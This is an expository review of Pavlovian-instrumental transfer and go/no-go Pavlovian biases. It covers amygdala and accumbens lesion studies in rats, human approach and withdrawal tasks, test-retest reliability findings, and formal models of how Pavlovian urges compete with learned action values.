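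| Group | Rats | Presses a minute without a cue | Specific transfer | General transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | 12 | 2.51 | Yes | Yes |
| Basolateral damage | 10 | 3.06 | No | Yes |
| Central damage | 10 | 3.55 | Yes | No |

Each kind of damage removed one form of transfer and spared the other. This suggests that specific transfer is not just a more demanding version of general transfer, since damage that abolished the general form should then have abolished the specific form too. The damaged rats could still press and learn what the sounds predicted. They pressed no more slowly than undamaged rats when no sound was playing, and all three groups learned to put their heads into the food tray when a sound came on.

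The groups were small, but the first experiment supports half of the pattern. In the basolateral group of 20 rats, a sound affected the lever for its own food no more than the lever for the other food, whereas rats with central damage still favoured the matching lever. The result also explained why some laboratories had found that basolateral damage abolished transfer and others that only central damage did. The laboratories that found an effect of basolateral damage had trained rats on two actions with two foods, which brings out specific transfer, while the others had used one lever and one cue, which mostly brings out general transfer.

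The nucleus accumbens, a region that links motivation to movement, is similarly divided. Corbit and Balleine (2011), in *The General and Outcome-Specific Forms of Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, damaged or temporarily silenced either its inner core or its surrounding shell, and found that general transfer depended on the core and specific transfer on the shell. According to *The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons*, the shell is unusual among the regions involved because it isn't needed for learning what the cue predicts or what the action earns. It seems to matter only when the animal combines the two.

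Specific transfer differs from the pigeon's peck because no rat is born with a tendency to press the left lever when it expects pellets. Corbit and Balleine think that the sound brings to mind the sensory features of the food, such as its taste, and that these bring to mind the action that earned it. A Pavlovian prediction thus prompts a movement that the rat learned for its results. General transfer is closer to a built-in response, since a rat needs no experience of a particular pairing to become more active when food is likely, but the movement that speeds up is still learned.

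### Cues for harm

A cue for something bad can hold back an action that earns something good, an effect called conditioned suppression. William Estes and B. F. Skinner described it in 1941 in rats that pressed a lever for food less often during a tone that came before a shock. In *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus* (Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues, 2015), rats licked less for sugar solution when they heard a tone that had preceded a foot shock. Damage to either the lateral or the central amygdala weakened the effect. So did damage to the lateral amygdala on one side of the brain and the central amygdala on the other, which left neither side with both parts intact.

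Suppression may occur simply because a rat that freezes can't lick. The cue would then be triggering a built-in response that prevents the learned one, whether or not it also reduces the rat's motivation to get sugar. Of all the effects in transfer experiments, suppression comes closest to an override.

But a cue for shock can also make a rat more active. Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, studied rats that had learned to avoid shock by shuttling from one side of a chamber to the other. A threat cue from separate training can make rats shuttle more. Damage to the lateral or central amygdala abolished this increase, and the suppression of licking depends on the same two areas. So a prediction of shock, relying on much the same circuitry, can stop a rat from collecting sugar or spur it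 to escape, depending on what the rat is doing when the cue comes on.

### Approach and withdrawal in people

Rats that press for food and rats that shuttle away from shock differ both in direction (towards or away from something) and in goal (making a gain or preventing a loss). *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011) separated these factors by paying people for both approaching and withdrawing.

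Forty-six people sorted pictures of mushrooms on a computer. In the approach half of the experiment, they could move the cursor onto a mushroom to collect it, or do nothing. In the withdrawal half, they could get rid of the mushroom, or do nothing and keep it. Some got rid of it by moving the cursor away, others by releasing a mouse button they had been holding down. Acting was right for half of the mushrooms and doing nothing was right for the rest. A correct choice usually earned 20 cents and a wrong one usually lost 20 cents. Approach and withdrawal therefore paid equally well, as did acting and doing nothing.

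People then watched five abstract patterns, each with its own sound. One pattern always came before a gain of one euro and one before a gain of ten cents. Two came before losses of the same sizes, and the fifth came before neither a gain nor a loss. In the test, the patterns filled the background while people kept sorting mushrooms. The screen no longer showed what they had won or lost, but they knew their choices still counted.

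Patterns that predicted a gain made people collect mushrooms more and throw them away less, and patterns that predicted a loss did the opposite. A predicted gain therefore favoured approach, and a predicted loss favoured withdrawal, whatever the action itself had paid. A general increase in activity can't explain the effect of the gain patterns, because people would then have thrown away more mushrooms too. Earnings can't explain it either, because throwing mushrooms away earned as much as collecting them.

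The approach result appeared in 45 of the 46 people, but the withdrawal result appeared in only 30. People were also reluctant to throw mushrooms away even before the patterns were introduced, although they had learned to collect and to discard equally well. Huys and colleagues suggest that this reluctance may itself be Pavlovian, because most correct choices in the task led to reward, and expecting reward works against withdrawal.

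The task cannot show whether the patterns acted on the movement or on its meaning. "Collect" and "throw away" are labels as well as directions, and the patterns affected releasing a button about as much as moving the cursor, even though releasing a button is barely a movement away from anything. The task also can't separate specific from general transfer, because money was the only outcome.

*Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer after human threat conditioning* used a real threat instead of lost money and reproduced only part of the pattern. It reports that a threat cue increased withdrawal responses but left approach responses unchanged. The experiment was smaller, with 21 people, and may have missed a modest effect on approach.

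People show both forms of transfer when they work to prevent unpleasant outcomes. In *Triggering Avoidance*, participants responded by squeezing a grip. A cue for a particular unpleasant outcome shifted their choice towards the response that prevented that outcome. General transfer affected how hard they squeezed but not which response they chose.

### Working for food that is no longer wanted

If cues worked only by making an animal want the outcome, transfer should decline when the outcome loses its value, as goal-directed actions do. Experimenters can test this by devaluing the outcome after both kinds of training and then presenting the cue.

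In rats, specific transfer has often persisted after the food lost its value. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (Panayi and Killcross, 2022) describes experiments by Peter Holland (2004) and others in which rats learned to associate a food with illness. The rats then avoided eating the food and worked less for it, but a cue for it still sent them to the lever that had earned it. Feeding rats until they are no longer hungry abolishes general transfer, while specific transfer remains.

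Panayi and Killcross suspected that one method of devaluation would remove a cue's specific effect where the others had failed. They gave rats an hour of unlimited access to one of two flavoured drinks just before the test. This makes the drink less attractive, but it might also make the flavour harder for the rat to bring to mind. If the cue works by calling up the flavour, it should then lose that effect.

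The first experiment gave 16 rats both levers at once. They favoured the lever for the drink they still wanted, whether the cue signalled that drink or the one they were full of. They may simply have been avoiding the lever for the unwanted drink, so a second experiment gave 14 rats one lever at a time. The matching cue raised pressing more than the other cues did, but only when the lever had earned the drink they still wanted. When the lever had earned the drink they were full of, a cue for the other drink still raised pressing, so the rats had not abandoned that lever altogether.

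Two other laboratories had found that specific transfer survived this kind of feeding. Both gave rats the two levers together, and before any cue came on, their rats were already pressing the lever for the unwanted food less than the other lever. A low starting rate leaves more room for an increase, which can make transfer look intact. Panayi and Killcross avoided this problem by letting pressing decline for ten minutes before the first cue, by which time the rats were pressing both levers at about the same rate.

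They did not measure the memory of the flavour, but infer that it had faded because earlier experiments seemed to rule out loss of value. Some evidence suggests that value can matter. In work by Colwill and Rescorla, rats usually responded to a cue after its food had lost value, but not when the cue had signalled food delivered straight into the mouth.

The human results are also divided. Watson and colleagues reported in 2014 that letting people eat their fill of a food did not reduce the food-seeking that its cue produced. *Triggering Avoidance* likewise reports no effect of devaluation on either form of transfer, though extra practice with the responses did strengthen the specific form. But Eder (2016), in *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, found that cues stopped producing food-seeking once the outcome had become aversive. These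 findings may be compatible, because expecting a foul taste gives someone a strong reason to avoid winning more of a food, while being full does not.

### Beliefs about which action will pay

People can respond to a cue for food they no longer want. In *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues (2019) defend the view that people who do this are still choosing the action with its outcome in mind, rather than responding to a cue that has bypassed their goals.

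During the test, a participant knows that one key used to earn chocolate and another crisps, but neither now produces anything visible, so there is no feedback. When a picture that used to come before chocolate appears on the screen, the participant can reasonably guess that chocolate is now available and that the chocolate key is more likely to earn a reward than the crisps key. The picture has changed the participant's belief about what the keys will do, and pressing the chocolate key is sensible given that belief.

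This can explain why the effect sometimes survives devaluation. A participant who has eaten enough chocolate loses almost nothing by pressing for more, and may prefer a likely win of something dull to an unlikely win of something nice. It also explains why the effect should vanish when winning would be unpleasant, as Eder found. If people are following a belief, convincing them that the picture has no bearing on which key pays should remove the effect, whereas telling someone that a loud bang is harmless may not stop them flinching at it.

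One set of findings in rats also fits this explanation. In Corbit and Balleine's experiments, damage to the basolateral amygdala removed specific transfer and stopped rats from cutting back on an action when its food had lost value. These rats could still tell the two foods apart, since they ate less of whichever one they had just been given, but they could no longer use this knowledge to choose between levers. Specific transfer and goal-directed choice therefore rely on some of the same brain circuitry.

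The results from rats whose food was paired with illness are harder to explain. A rat that believes the left lever will deliver a food that made it sick has a reason to leave the lever alone, yet the cue for that food still made rats favour that lever. Perhaps the rat expects the food without having its unpleasantness in mind at that moment, but then the action is no longer goal-directed in the usual sense.

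A belief about which action pays doesn't explain the mushroom results either. Throwing mushrooms away had earned as much money as collecting them, so a background pattern that predicted money gave people no reason to prefer one action over the other. Huys and colleagues also told people to keep sorting as before. But they didn't tell them that the backgrounds were irrelevant, and they accept that people may have deliberately taken the backgrounds into account. Even then, people's deliberate choices would have been influenced by a prediction of gain or loss that gave no information about which action was better.

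The harder squeezing in *Triggering Avoidance* is also difficult for the belief account to explain, because believing that a response works is a reason to choose it but not to make it more forcefully. The belief account is therefore most convincing for specific transfer in people, especially when they have to guess and there is no penalty for a wrong guess. It explains less well general transfer and the link between expected gain and approach, both of which more closely resemble the built-in responses of other animals.

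### Cues for alcohol and other drugs

Researchers are interested in transfer partly because people often return to a drug after encountering something they associate with it. *Effective Connectivity during an Avoidance-Based Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer Task* gives the example of a smoker who sees an ashtray, and mentions a proposal that transfer could also explain relapse during withdrawal. According to this proposal, people take the drug to end the discomfort of abstinence, and a cue they associate with this discomfort makes them seek the drug more.

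Some animal evidence suggests that alcohol cues have unusually broad effects. *Changes in Dopamine Transmission in the Nucleus Accumbens Shell and Core* describes an experiment by Corbit and colleagues in which rats pressed one lever for alcohol and another for sugar. A sugar cue increased pressing only on the sugar lever, while an alcohol cue increased pressing on both. Silencing the core of the nucleus accumbens weakened the alcohol cue's effect, and silencing the shell weakened the sugar cue's effect, consistent with the core supporting general transfer and the shell supporting specific transfer.

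If drinkers respond in the same way, a bar sign could energize whatever reward-seeking they were already engaged in, as well as remind them of a drink. But these rats had the levers in front of them, and pressing took little effort. A person who relapses may have to travel to a shop, spend money and break a promise, and other considerations could intervene at many points. Finding out whether strong transfer in the laboratory makes relapse more likely would require following patients after treatment. Even then, a correlation would not show whether strong transfer had led people to drink or years of drinking had strengthened the transfer.

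### How much control the cue takes

A cue can strongly influence which learned action people choose without fully determining it. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and cue-guided behavior in humans*, people chose between two learned actions while an irrelevant cue for one of the rewards was showing. On average, they made 8.28 responses that matched the cue and 2.25 that did not, so they still chose the other action about a fifth of the time.

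In these experiments, the cue typically makes a rat press faster, a person squeeze harder, or either switch to another learned action. An override would have to do more than that. The freezing rat comes close to showing one, and a cue for food can also interrupt work for food.

In *Flexible control of Pavlovian-instrumental transfer based on expected reward value*, Marshall, Halbout and colleagues (2023) studied this interruption in 26 rats that had learned to press a lever for pellets. Separately, they played the rats 30-second sounds that ended with one, three or nine pellets. The sound for one pellet increased pressing, while the sounds for three or nine reduced it and tended to draw the rats to the food tray more. If a cue's power to invigorate grew with the state value V, the sound for nine pellets should have produced the most pressing.

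Marshall and colleagues explain this in terms of foraging. Searching helps an animal when food is scarce, but when a large meal is about to arrive at a known place, searching elsewhere risks losing it. They propose that the rat suppresses its urge to work so that it is ready to collect the food.

There was little evidence that the rats pressed the lever less during the sound simply because their heads were in the tray. Periods with more tray visits rarely had less pressing, and the two responses interfered with each other for only about a second at a time. Rats often pressed the lever and then checked the tray as a single sequence. So they kept pressing during the sound, though less often, instead of being locked into a waiting posture.

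A second experiment tested whether the interruption was automatic. Sixteen rats learned that one sound predicted three banana pellets and another predicted three chocolate pellets. Marshall and colleagues then made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the flavours, without playing either sound. In the test, the sound for the flavour that the rats still liked reduced pressing and sent them to the tray. The sound for the other flavour had little effect on pressing and sent them to the tray less. The rats had not heard that sound since before the illness, so they could not have learned from experience to respond to it less. A cue that holds back an action may therefore do so only while the animal still wants what the cue predicts.

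## Go/no-go tasks in people: acting for reward and holding back under threat

Transfer experiments train the cue and the action separately, but outside the laboratory people usually have to learn about both at once. Go/no-go tasks also combine the two. People learn whether each picture on a screen signals money to be won or lost, and whether to respond to it by pressing a button (a "go" response) or by not pressing it (a "no-go" response).

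### Four pictures and two responses

In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) tested 47 adults. On each trial, participants saw one of four abstract pictures, then a circle on the left or right of the screen. They could press the key for that side or do nothing. An arrow then showed a win or loss of £1, or a bar showed neither. Participants knew that each picture had one correct response and that the feedback would sometimes be misleading, but they had to learn by trial and error which pictures required a press. Each picture appeared 60 times.

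| Condition | Correct response | After a correct response | After a wrong response | Pavlovian bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | Win £1 on 80% of trials | Win £1 on 20% | Helps |
| No-go to win | Hold back | Win £1 on 80% | Win £1 on 20% | Hinders |
| Go to avoid losing | Press | Lose £1 on 20% | Lose £1 on 80% | Hinders |
| No-go to avoid losing | Hold back | Lose £1 on 20% | Lose £1 on 80% | Helps |

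Most earlier experiments on human learning had used only the first and last conditions, where the Pavlovian bias favors the correct response, so nobody could tell whether people had learned that response or were following the bias.

People were better at pressing when it won money than when it prevented a loss, and better at holding back when it prevented a loss than when it won money (p < 0.001 for each difference). If they had learned only from results, they should have done about equally well in all four conditions, because the correct response improves the odds by the same amount in every row. Indifference to wins or to losses can't explain the pattern, since overall they learned as well from one as from the other. They also found pressing easier to learn than holding back, so they were at a disadvantage in the no-go-to-win condition for two reasons.

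Of the 47 participants, 21 did not learn the task by the researchers' arbitrary threshold, which required correct responses on 60 per cent of all trials and on 80 per cent in every condition during the second half. They failed in the conditions where the Pavlovian bias opposed the correct response. Two of the people tested in a brain scanner were right more than 80 per cent of the time in three conditions, but held back so rarely in the no-go-to-win condition that the researchers had to leave them out of one analysis.

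In their later review, Guitart-Masip and colleagues note that some people do much worse than chance on no-go-to-win trials, and compare this with an omission schedule, in which a pigeon's peck always cancels the grain. The comparison is good but inexact, because a wrong press in this task still won £1 one time in five, and that occasional win may have encouraged some people to keep pressing.

### A formula for the bias

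To measure the bias, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person's choices. It updates an action value Q for each response to a picture and a state value V for the picture itself, as in the earlier pigeon example, and then gives each response a weight:

weight of "go" = Q(go) + b + πV

weight of "no-go" = Q(no-go)

The constant b is a general readiness to press, the same for every picture. The parameter π, which is never negative, sets how strongly the state value affects pressing. If the picture predicts a win, V is positive and πV adds to the weight of "go". If it predicts a loss, V is negative and πV subtracts from it. The chance of a press depends on the difference between the two weights:

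chance of "go" = 1 / (1 + e^(weight of "no-go" − weight of "go"))

Suppose someone has partly learned a no-go-to-win picture, so that Q(go) = 0.2, Q(no-go) = 0.8 and V = 0.6. Let b = 0.2 and π = 0.5.

| Biases included | Weight of "go" | Weight of "no-go" | Chance of a wrong press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 35.4% |
| b only | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.8 | 40.1% |
| b and πV | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.8 | 47.5% |

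This person has learned that holding back is much better and still presses almost half the time. The bias is a long way from an override, since it only shifts the odds, but here it uses up most of the advantage that learning has produced. (The full model also includes a small proportion of random choices, which the example ignores.)

The pull towards pressing grows as the person learns to hold back. Someone who always held back would win on 80 per cent of trials, so V would climb towards 0.8 and πV towards 0.4. The weight of "go" would then reach 0.8, equal to the weight of "no-go", and the person would again choose at random. The other incongruent condition, pressing to avoid losing, is easier. Someone who always presses still loses on 20 per cent of trials, so V settles near −0.2 and takes only 0.1 off the weight of "go", while b favours pressing, which is the correct response.

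The researchers built this model in steps. Without b, it could not explain why people began by pressing more than half the time at every picture, though having just practised pressing for 20 trials may have contributed. With b but without πV, it still failed to capture the difference between winning and losing conditions, most visibly in no-go to win. Adding πV fit the data best, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, and the model then predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance. A version that let people care more about wins than losses, or the reverse, did not fit as well.

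A good fit shows that people chose as if an expected win made them readier to press. The scans of 30 participants gave no direct evidence that the brain computes anything like πV, because V and Q were too closely correlated in this task for the researchers to separate their traces in the brain. When a picture called for holding back, learners had more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in stopping a movement, but non-learners did not. Holding back for a reward may therefore take active restraint, though a difference between two groups can't show that this activity made the learners succeed.

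### What happens with practice

The people in that experiment did the task once. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) had people do it repeatedly, as an online game in which they decided which robots to repair. A coloured light showed whether a robot offered points to win or threatened points to lose. In the first experiment, 103 people learned about eight robots over 240 trials, and most of them came back 3, 14 and 28 days later. They chose correctly on 85 per cent of trials in the first session and scored near the maximum in every later session. The Pavlovian bias, measured as the gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent trials, shrank by half or more.

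Zorowitz and colleagues suspected that people had worked out the task's structure. Each block contained one robot of each type, so anyone who had found the winning robot that needed repair could deduce that the other winning robot should be left alone. Comments from several participants suggested that they had reasoned this way, and responses became faster in later sessions. Deducing the answer shortens the trial-and-error phase, in which the bias usually does the most harm.

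In the second experiment, 110 people saw 24 robots per session, each for only 8 to 12 trials. The batches did not always contain one robot of each type, so people could no longer deduce a robot's type from the others. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, and the Pavlovian bias was about 5 points larger. On the first day, most people did no better than chance in the no-go-to-win condition. The bias declined slightly by the second session and then held steady.

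The second version gave people both less time with each robot and less opportunity to deduce the answer, and either change could have made the bias persist. The researchers also excluded about three in ten recruits in each experiment, mostly for inattentive answers or for failing the easy go-to-win condition, so the results come from people who could at least manage that condition.

Practice seems to reduce the bias in other versions too. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had people repeat a four-picture task every week for 12 weeks. Accuracy rose in every condition except go to win, where it was already close to the maximum. The estimate of π fell, even when the researchers left out the first week, so early confusion about the instructions was not the reason.

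### Whether the same people stay biased

A group's average bias can stay the same from one session to the next even if individuals' rankings change. Researchers check for this with test-retest correlations. A value of 1 means that people rank in the same order in both sessions, from strongest bias to weakest, while a value near 0 means that their order in the first session barely helps predict their order in the second.

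The lowest estimate of test-retest reliability comes from the largest sample. In *Change, stability, and instability in the Pavlovian guidance of behaviour*, Moutoussis, Bullmore and colleagues (2018) tested 817 people aged 14 to 24 and retested 556 of them about 18 months later. The Pavlovian parameter had a correlation of 0.10 between the two tests, so scores on the first accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in scores on the second. In a smaller group of 61 people retested after six months, they detected no correlation.

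Reliability is only a little better when the gap between tests is shorter. Pike, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, retested 58 people after at least two weeks. Correlations between the two sessions for accuracy ranged from 0.18 in the no-go-to-win condition to about 0.50 in the go-to-avoid-losing condition, and many of the model's parameters were less stable than accuracy. Zorowitz and colleagues cite another two-week experiment in which the correlation for the bias was 0.40 when researchers calculated it from accuracy and 0.25 when they estimated it with a model.

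These figures are compatible with a real bias. The young people in the sample of Moutoussis and colleagues did worse on incongruent trials than on the matching congruent ones in both sessions, early and late. Suppose the bias lowered everyone's accuracy by exactly ten percentage points. The average effect would be clear, but any differences between people's scores would be measurement error, so the retest correlation would be close to zero. A low correlation does mean that one session's score can't be treated as a lasting feature of a person. It also makes it hard to tell whether a patient's bias has changed during treatment, and it weakens any measured link between the bias and something else, such as anxiety.

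People's biases may also change. Schurr and colleagues simulated participants whose parameters never varied, and their method recovered almost perfect stability. In real participants, the bias parameter π scored only 0.48 on a measure of how much variation comes from lasting differences between people. They conclude that a person's bias shifts from week to week. This conclusion depends on the model describing people's choices well, since a poor model could produce shifting estimates from steady behaviour.

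Some of the instability comes from the task. When people score near the maximum, they differ too little to be ranked consistently. In the first experiment by Zorowitz and colleagues, the correlations were 0.40 for the urge to press for wins and 0.47 for the urge to hold back under threat of loss. In the second, which used many new robots, they rose to 0.71 and 0.69. The statistical method estimates everyone's parameters together and reduces the influence of noisy scores, which tends to raise such correlations, but it can't account for the improvement because both experiments used it.

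### Children, adolescents and adults

In *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning*, Raab and Hartley (2020) tested 61 people aged 8 to 25 with robots that gave or took tickets. They expected the bias to decline steadily with age, but the median estimate of π was 1.39 for children up to 12, 0.23 for adolescents aged 13 to 17, and 0.40 for adults. The children's estimates varied widely, with the middle half between 0.50 and 2.69. Raab and Hartley suggest that a weaker bias could help adolescents try both action and restraint at an age when many situations are new to them.

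The later part of this curve has some support. In *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues (2024) tested 93 people aged 12 to 42 and found a stronger bias in older participants, though the correlation with age was weak (0.23). Moutoussis and colleagues found little relation to age in a much larger sample aged 14 to 24, a period when the bias should have been rising. They also tested people twice, but this does not separate the effects of age and practice, because each person was both older and more practised at the second test. In their sample, people with higher IQs tended to have a weaker bias.

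The older people in the experiment by Scholz and colleagues had a stronger bias but still got more trials right overall, partly because their choices followed good feedback more consistently. The bias hinders people on incongruent trials but helps them on congruent ones, so the total score is a poor measure of how biased someone is.

### Money today or in four months

The standard task compares gains with losses. Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2025), in *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population*, offered only gains and varied when they would arrive. Each of 389 participants first chose repeatedly between €28 in 120 days and a smaller amount today, until the researchers found an immediate amount that the person liked about as much as the delayed €28. Participants then learned which of four gems to collect with a key press. Two gems offered the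 immediate amount and two the delayed one, and a coloured edge showed which.

People pressed more often for the immediate money, whether or not pressing was correct. Someone with the average press rate of 58 per cent would press on an estimated 63 per cent or so of trials for money today and about 53 per cent for money later. The effect did not fade over the 200 trials. But individuals differed widely, and many showed no effect or the reverse.

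Each person had treated the two amounts as equal in the earlier choices, so a difference in considered value is unlikely to explain the extra pressing. The immediacy of the reward apparently adds to the urge to act, which supports Dayan and colleagues' suggestion that some human short-sightedness is Pavlovian approach. The bias is also more graded than the win-or-lose version implies, because both cues predicted something good and one still drew more presses.

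### Reflex, expectation or easier learning

The term πV describes the asymmetry but does not explain its origin. In their review, Guitart-Masip and colleagues regard it as hardwired. The go/no-go evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from pigeons and chicks, whose responses to food signals resemble feeding. Pressing a key does not resemble a natural way to get money, and every participant has spent years learning about rewards and punishments. If any of the asymmetry is innate, it is probably a general readiness to move when reward seems likely, which is then expressed through whatever movement the task allows.

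People might instead have learned from experience that they usually have to act to get good things and that keeping still is often the safest response to a threat. Moutoussis and colleagues consider a version of this idea in which the bias is a prior belief that people revise as they learn about a particular setting. That would explain why the bias weakens with practice and is so unstable over months. But a reflex could also weaken if the brain gives it less weight when people turn out to control the outcomes.

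The second robot experiment is a problem for the belief explanation. Pressing was correct for exactly half of the winning robots and half of the losing ones, so people had ample evidence within one session that wins and action were unrelated. Yet they still showed the bias when new robots appeared days later. An expectation built up over decades might survive a few hundred trials in an online game, so the result counts mainly against a belief that people revise quickly.

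A third explanation concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which behaviour produced an outcome. People who win after pressing can easily credit the press, but when they win after doing nothing, there is no distinct event to credit, so they may learn little from the win. Likewise, people who lose money after doing nothing may not blame the inaction. They would then be slow to learn both incongruent conditions even if they had no built-in urge to press or hold back.

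Scholz and colleagues used a task that can partly separate a Pavlovian urge to act from better credit for rewarded actions. For each picture, people could press left, press right or do nothing, and only one of the three was correct. A Pavlovian urge should make either press more likely as soon as a picture promises a win, whereas better credit should make people repeat the particular press that was rewarded. The general urge grew with age, but the effect on particular presses showed no detectable relation to age, which suggests that the two are different processes. Both could contribute to the errors in the simpler task, which in effect has only one press.

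Guitart-Masip and colleagues point out that early luck could add to the problem, because a person who wins after a wrong press might keep pressing and never learn that holding back earns more. Their model without πV already allows for this, since it starts with a bias towards pressing and updates only the value of the response just made. It still failed to reproduce the results, so early luck is unlikely to explain them fully.

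The strongest evidence against a pure learning explanation comes from people who already knew the task. When researchers told people what each picture required and gave them plenty of practice, errors almost disappeared, with more than 95 per cent of choices correct in all conditions, but people were still slower to press when they were trying to avoid a loss. Difficulty in assigning credit can't explain this delay, because they already knew the correct responses, so the threat seems to act on the response itself.

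People who had been told the rule showed no similar sign of difficulty when they had to hold back for a reward. Perhaps the errors in that condition come mostly from learning and go away once people know the rule. But response times can reveal difficulty only when people press, so they would miss any difficulty in successfully holding back. Recording muscle activity in the finger could show whether people who correctly hold back for a reward have started to press and then stopped themselves.

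## Formal models of the competition between response and plan

The go/no-go model adds a Pavlovian urge to what a person has learned. Dayan and colleagues' model of a pigeon on an omission schedule divides control between the urge and the learned values, so increasing the influence of one reduces that of the other. It predicts how often a bird should keep pecking even after it has fully learned that a peck cancels the grain.

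### From learned values to a peck

Count grain as 1 and no grain as 0. The bird learns a value for the lit key, V, and a value for each action, Q(withhold) and Q(peck), using the update rule given earlier. If it chose only by results, its chance of holding back would depend on the gap between the two action values:

p(withhold) = σ(μ(Q(withhold) − Q(peck)))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows. The parameter μ sets how reliably the bird chooses the action with the higher value. With μ = 5, a bird that has learned the schedule, so that Q(withhold) = 1 and Q(peck) = 0, withholds its peck on 99.3 per cent of trials, since σ(5) = 0.993.

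The model then subtracts V from each Q to give what reinforcement learning researchers call the action's advantage, which is positive if the action does better than the bird's average. Subtracting the same number from both Qs doesn't change the gap between them, so the bird's behaviour stays the same.

The Pavlovian urge treats the two actions differently. It adds V to pecking and nothing to withholding, because an expectation of food makes a pigeon approach and peck. The urge has weight ω and the advantages have the remaining 1 − ω:

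strength of withholding = (1 − ω)(Q(withhold) − V)

strength of pecking = (1 − ω)(Q(peck) − V) + ωV

Subtracting the second line from the first removes V from the instrumental part but leaves it in the Pavlovian part:

p(withhold) = σ(μ((1 − ω)(Q(withhold) − Q(peck)) − ωV))

The last term, −ωV, produces the misbehaviour. The more grain the bird expects when the key lights up, the less likely it is to hold back, even though holding back is how it gets the grain.

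### Why the pecking limits itself

Once the bird has learned the schedule, Q(withhold) is 1 and Q(peck) is 0. V is the average amount of grain per trial, and since the bird gets grain only when it holds back, V settles at p(withhold) itself. Writing p for both gives:

p = σ(μ(1 − ω − ωp))

The right side falls as p rises, so only one value of p satisfies the equation, and we can find it by trial and error. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the equation becomes p = σ(1 − 4p). A guess of 0.5 gives 0.27 on the right, which is lower than the guess, and a guess of 0.3 gives 0.45, which is higher. The two sides are equal at about p = 0.38.

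| Pavlovian weight ω | Equation when μ = 5 | Trials on which the bird holds back | Trials on which it pecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = σ(5) | 99% | 1% |
| 0.2 | p = σ(4 − p) | 95% | 5% |
| 2/3 | p = σ(1.67 − 3.33p) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | p = σ(1 − 4p) | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | p = σ(−5p) | 24% | 76% |

In the last row, the learned action values have no influence, yet the bird still holds back on about a quarter of trials. Pecking has lost it so much grain that V has dropped to 0.24, and a weak expectation of grain produces only a weak urge to peck. If the grain came whatever the bird did, as in ordinary autoshaping, V would stay at 1, the two action values would be equal, and a bird with ω = 0.8 would peck on 98 per cent of trials instead of 62.

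The response limits itself only if it weakens the prediction that triggers it. The Brelands' pigs still got their food after rooting at the coins, so the coins kept predicting food. That may be one reason their rooting kept getting worse, whereas pigeons on an omission schedule usually keep some of their grain.

A bird's rate of pecking does not determine its ω, because the rate also depends on μ, and nobody knows μ for Schwartz's four pigeons. If μ were 5, their rates of 47 to 66 per cent would imply weights between about 0.64 and 0.85. But at ω = 0.8, a bird with μ = 5 would hold back on about 38 per cent of trials, and a much more decisive bird on closer to 25 per cent. The equation also describes only where behaviour settles, if it settles. Dayan and colleagues note that pecking can become unstable or even oscillate in some birds, but they did not simulate this.

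### A light that captures routes to food

Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze to show how a Pavlovian pull could distort a longer course of action than a pigeon's choice of whether to peck a key. The maze has 8 by 12 squares, with food just inside an n-shaped fence. Each step of distance reduces the food's value by a tenth, so food ten steps away is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35, of its full value. The agent already knows the maze, and without distractions it takes close to the shortest route.

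A light that has signalled food in the past then comes on elsewhere in the maze, but going to it now gains the agent nothing. At each square, the model blends the agent's preferences for moves towards the food and towards the light, giving the light a weight of ω. When ω is small, the agent still reaches the food from most squares. At middling values, the outcome depends on where it starts, and when ω is large, it goes to the light from almost anywhere. Dayan and colleagues call the region from which the agent will probably visit the light first an "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole.

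The smell of a bakery might stop someone who walks past it, and it might also affect which street they take to work. Dayan and colleagues think the Pavlovian and instrumental controllers can share a goal in such lapses, as they do in the pigeon. A popular explanation is instead that an emotional system with short-term goals competes with a deliberative system with long-term ones. As an example of a shared goal, an animal will learn to press a lever that turns on a light previously paired with food (instrumental), and will approach the light once it is on (Pavlovian). Dayan and colleagues suggest that what people call willpower may amount to reducing the influence of the Pavlovian response.

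The maze is an illustration, not evidence that animals behave this way. The agent can see the light from every square, the light and the food have the same nominal value, and neither loses its pull through experience. The simulated pull also follows the best path to the light, even around the fence, while a real animal's approach may be cruder. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that dogs released far from food ran around a boomerang-shaped fence to reach it, but dogs released close to the food ran straight at it and failed to reach it. An animal that behaved like this in the maze could get stuck at the fence and reach neither the food nor the light.

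### What sets the Pavlovian weight

In both simulations, the researchers chose ω by hand. They expect that evolution set it fairly high in real animals, but allow that experience could adjust it. Three of them had earlier proposed that the brain divides control between planning and habit according to how reliable each one's estimates seem. An animal could likewise judge its Pavlovian responses by their past record.

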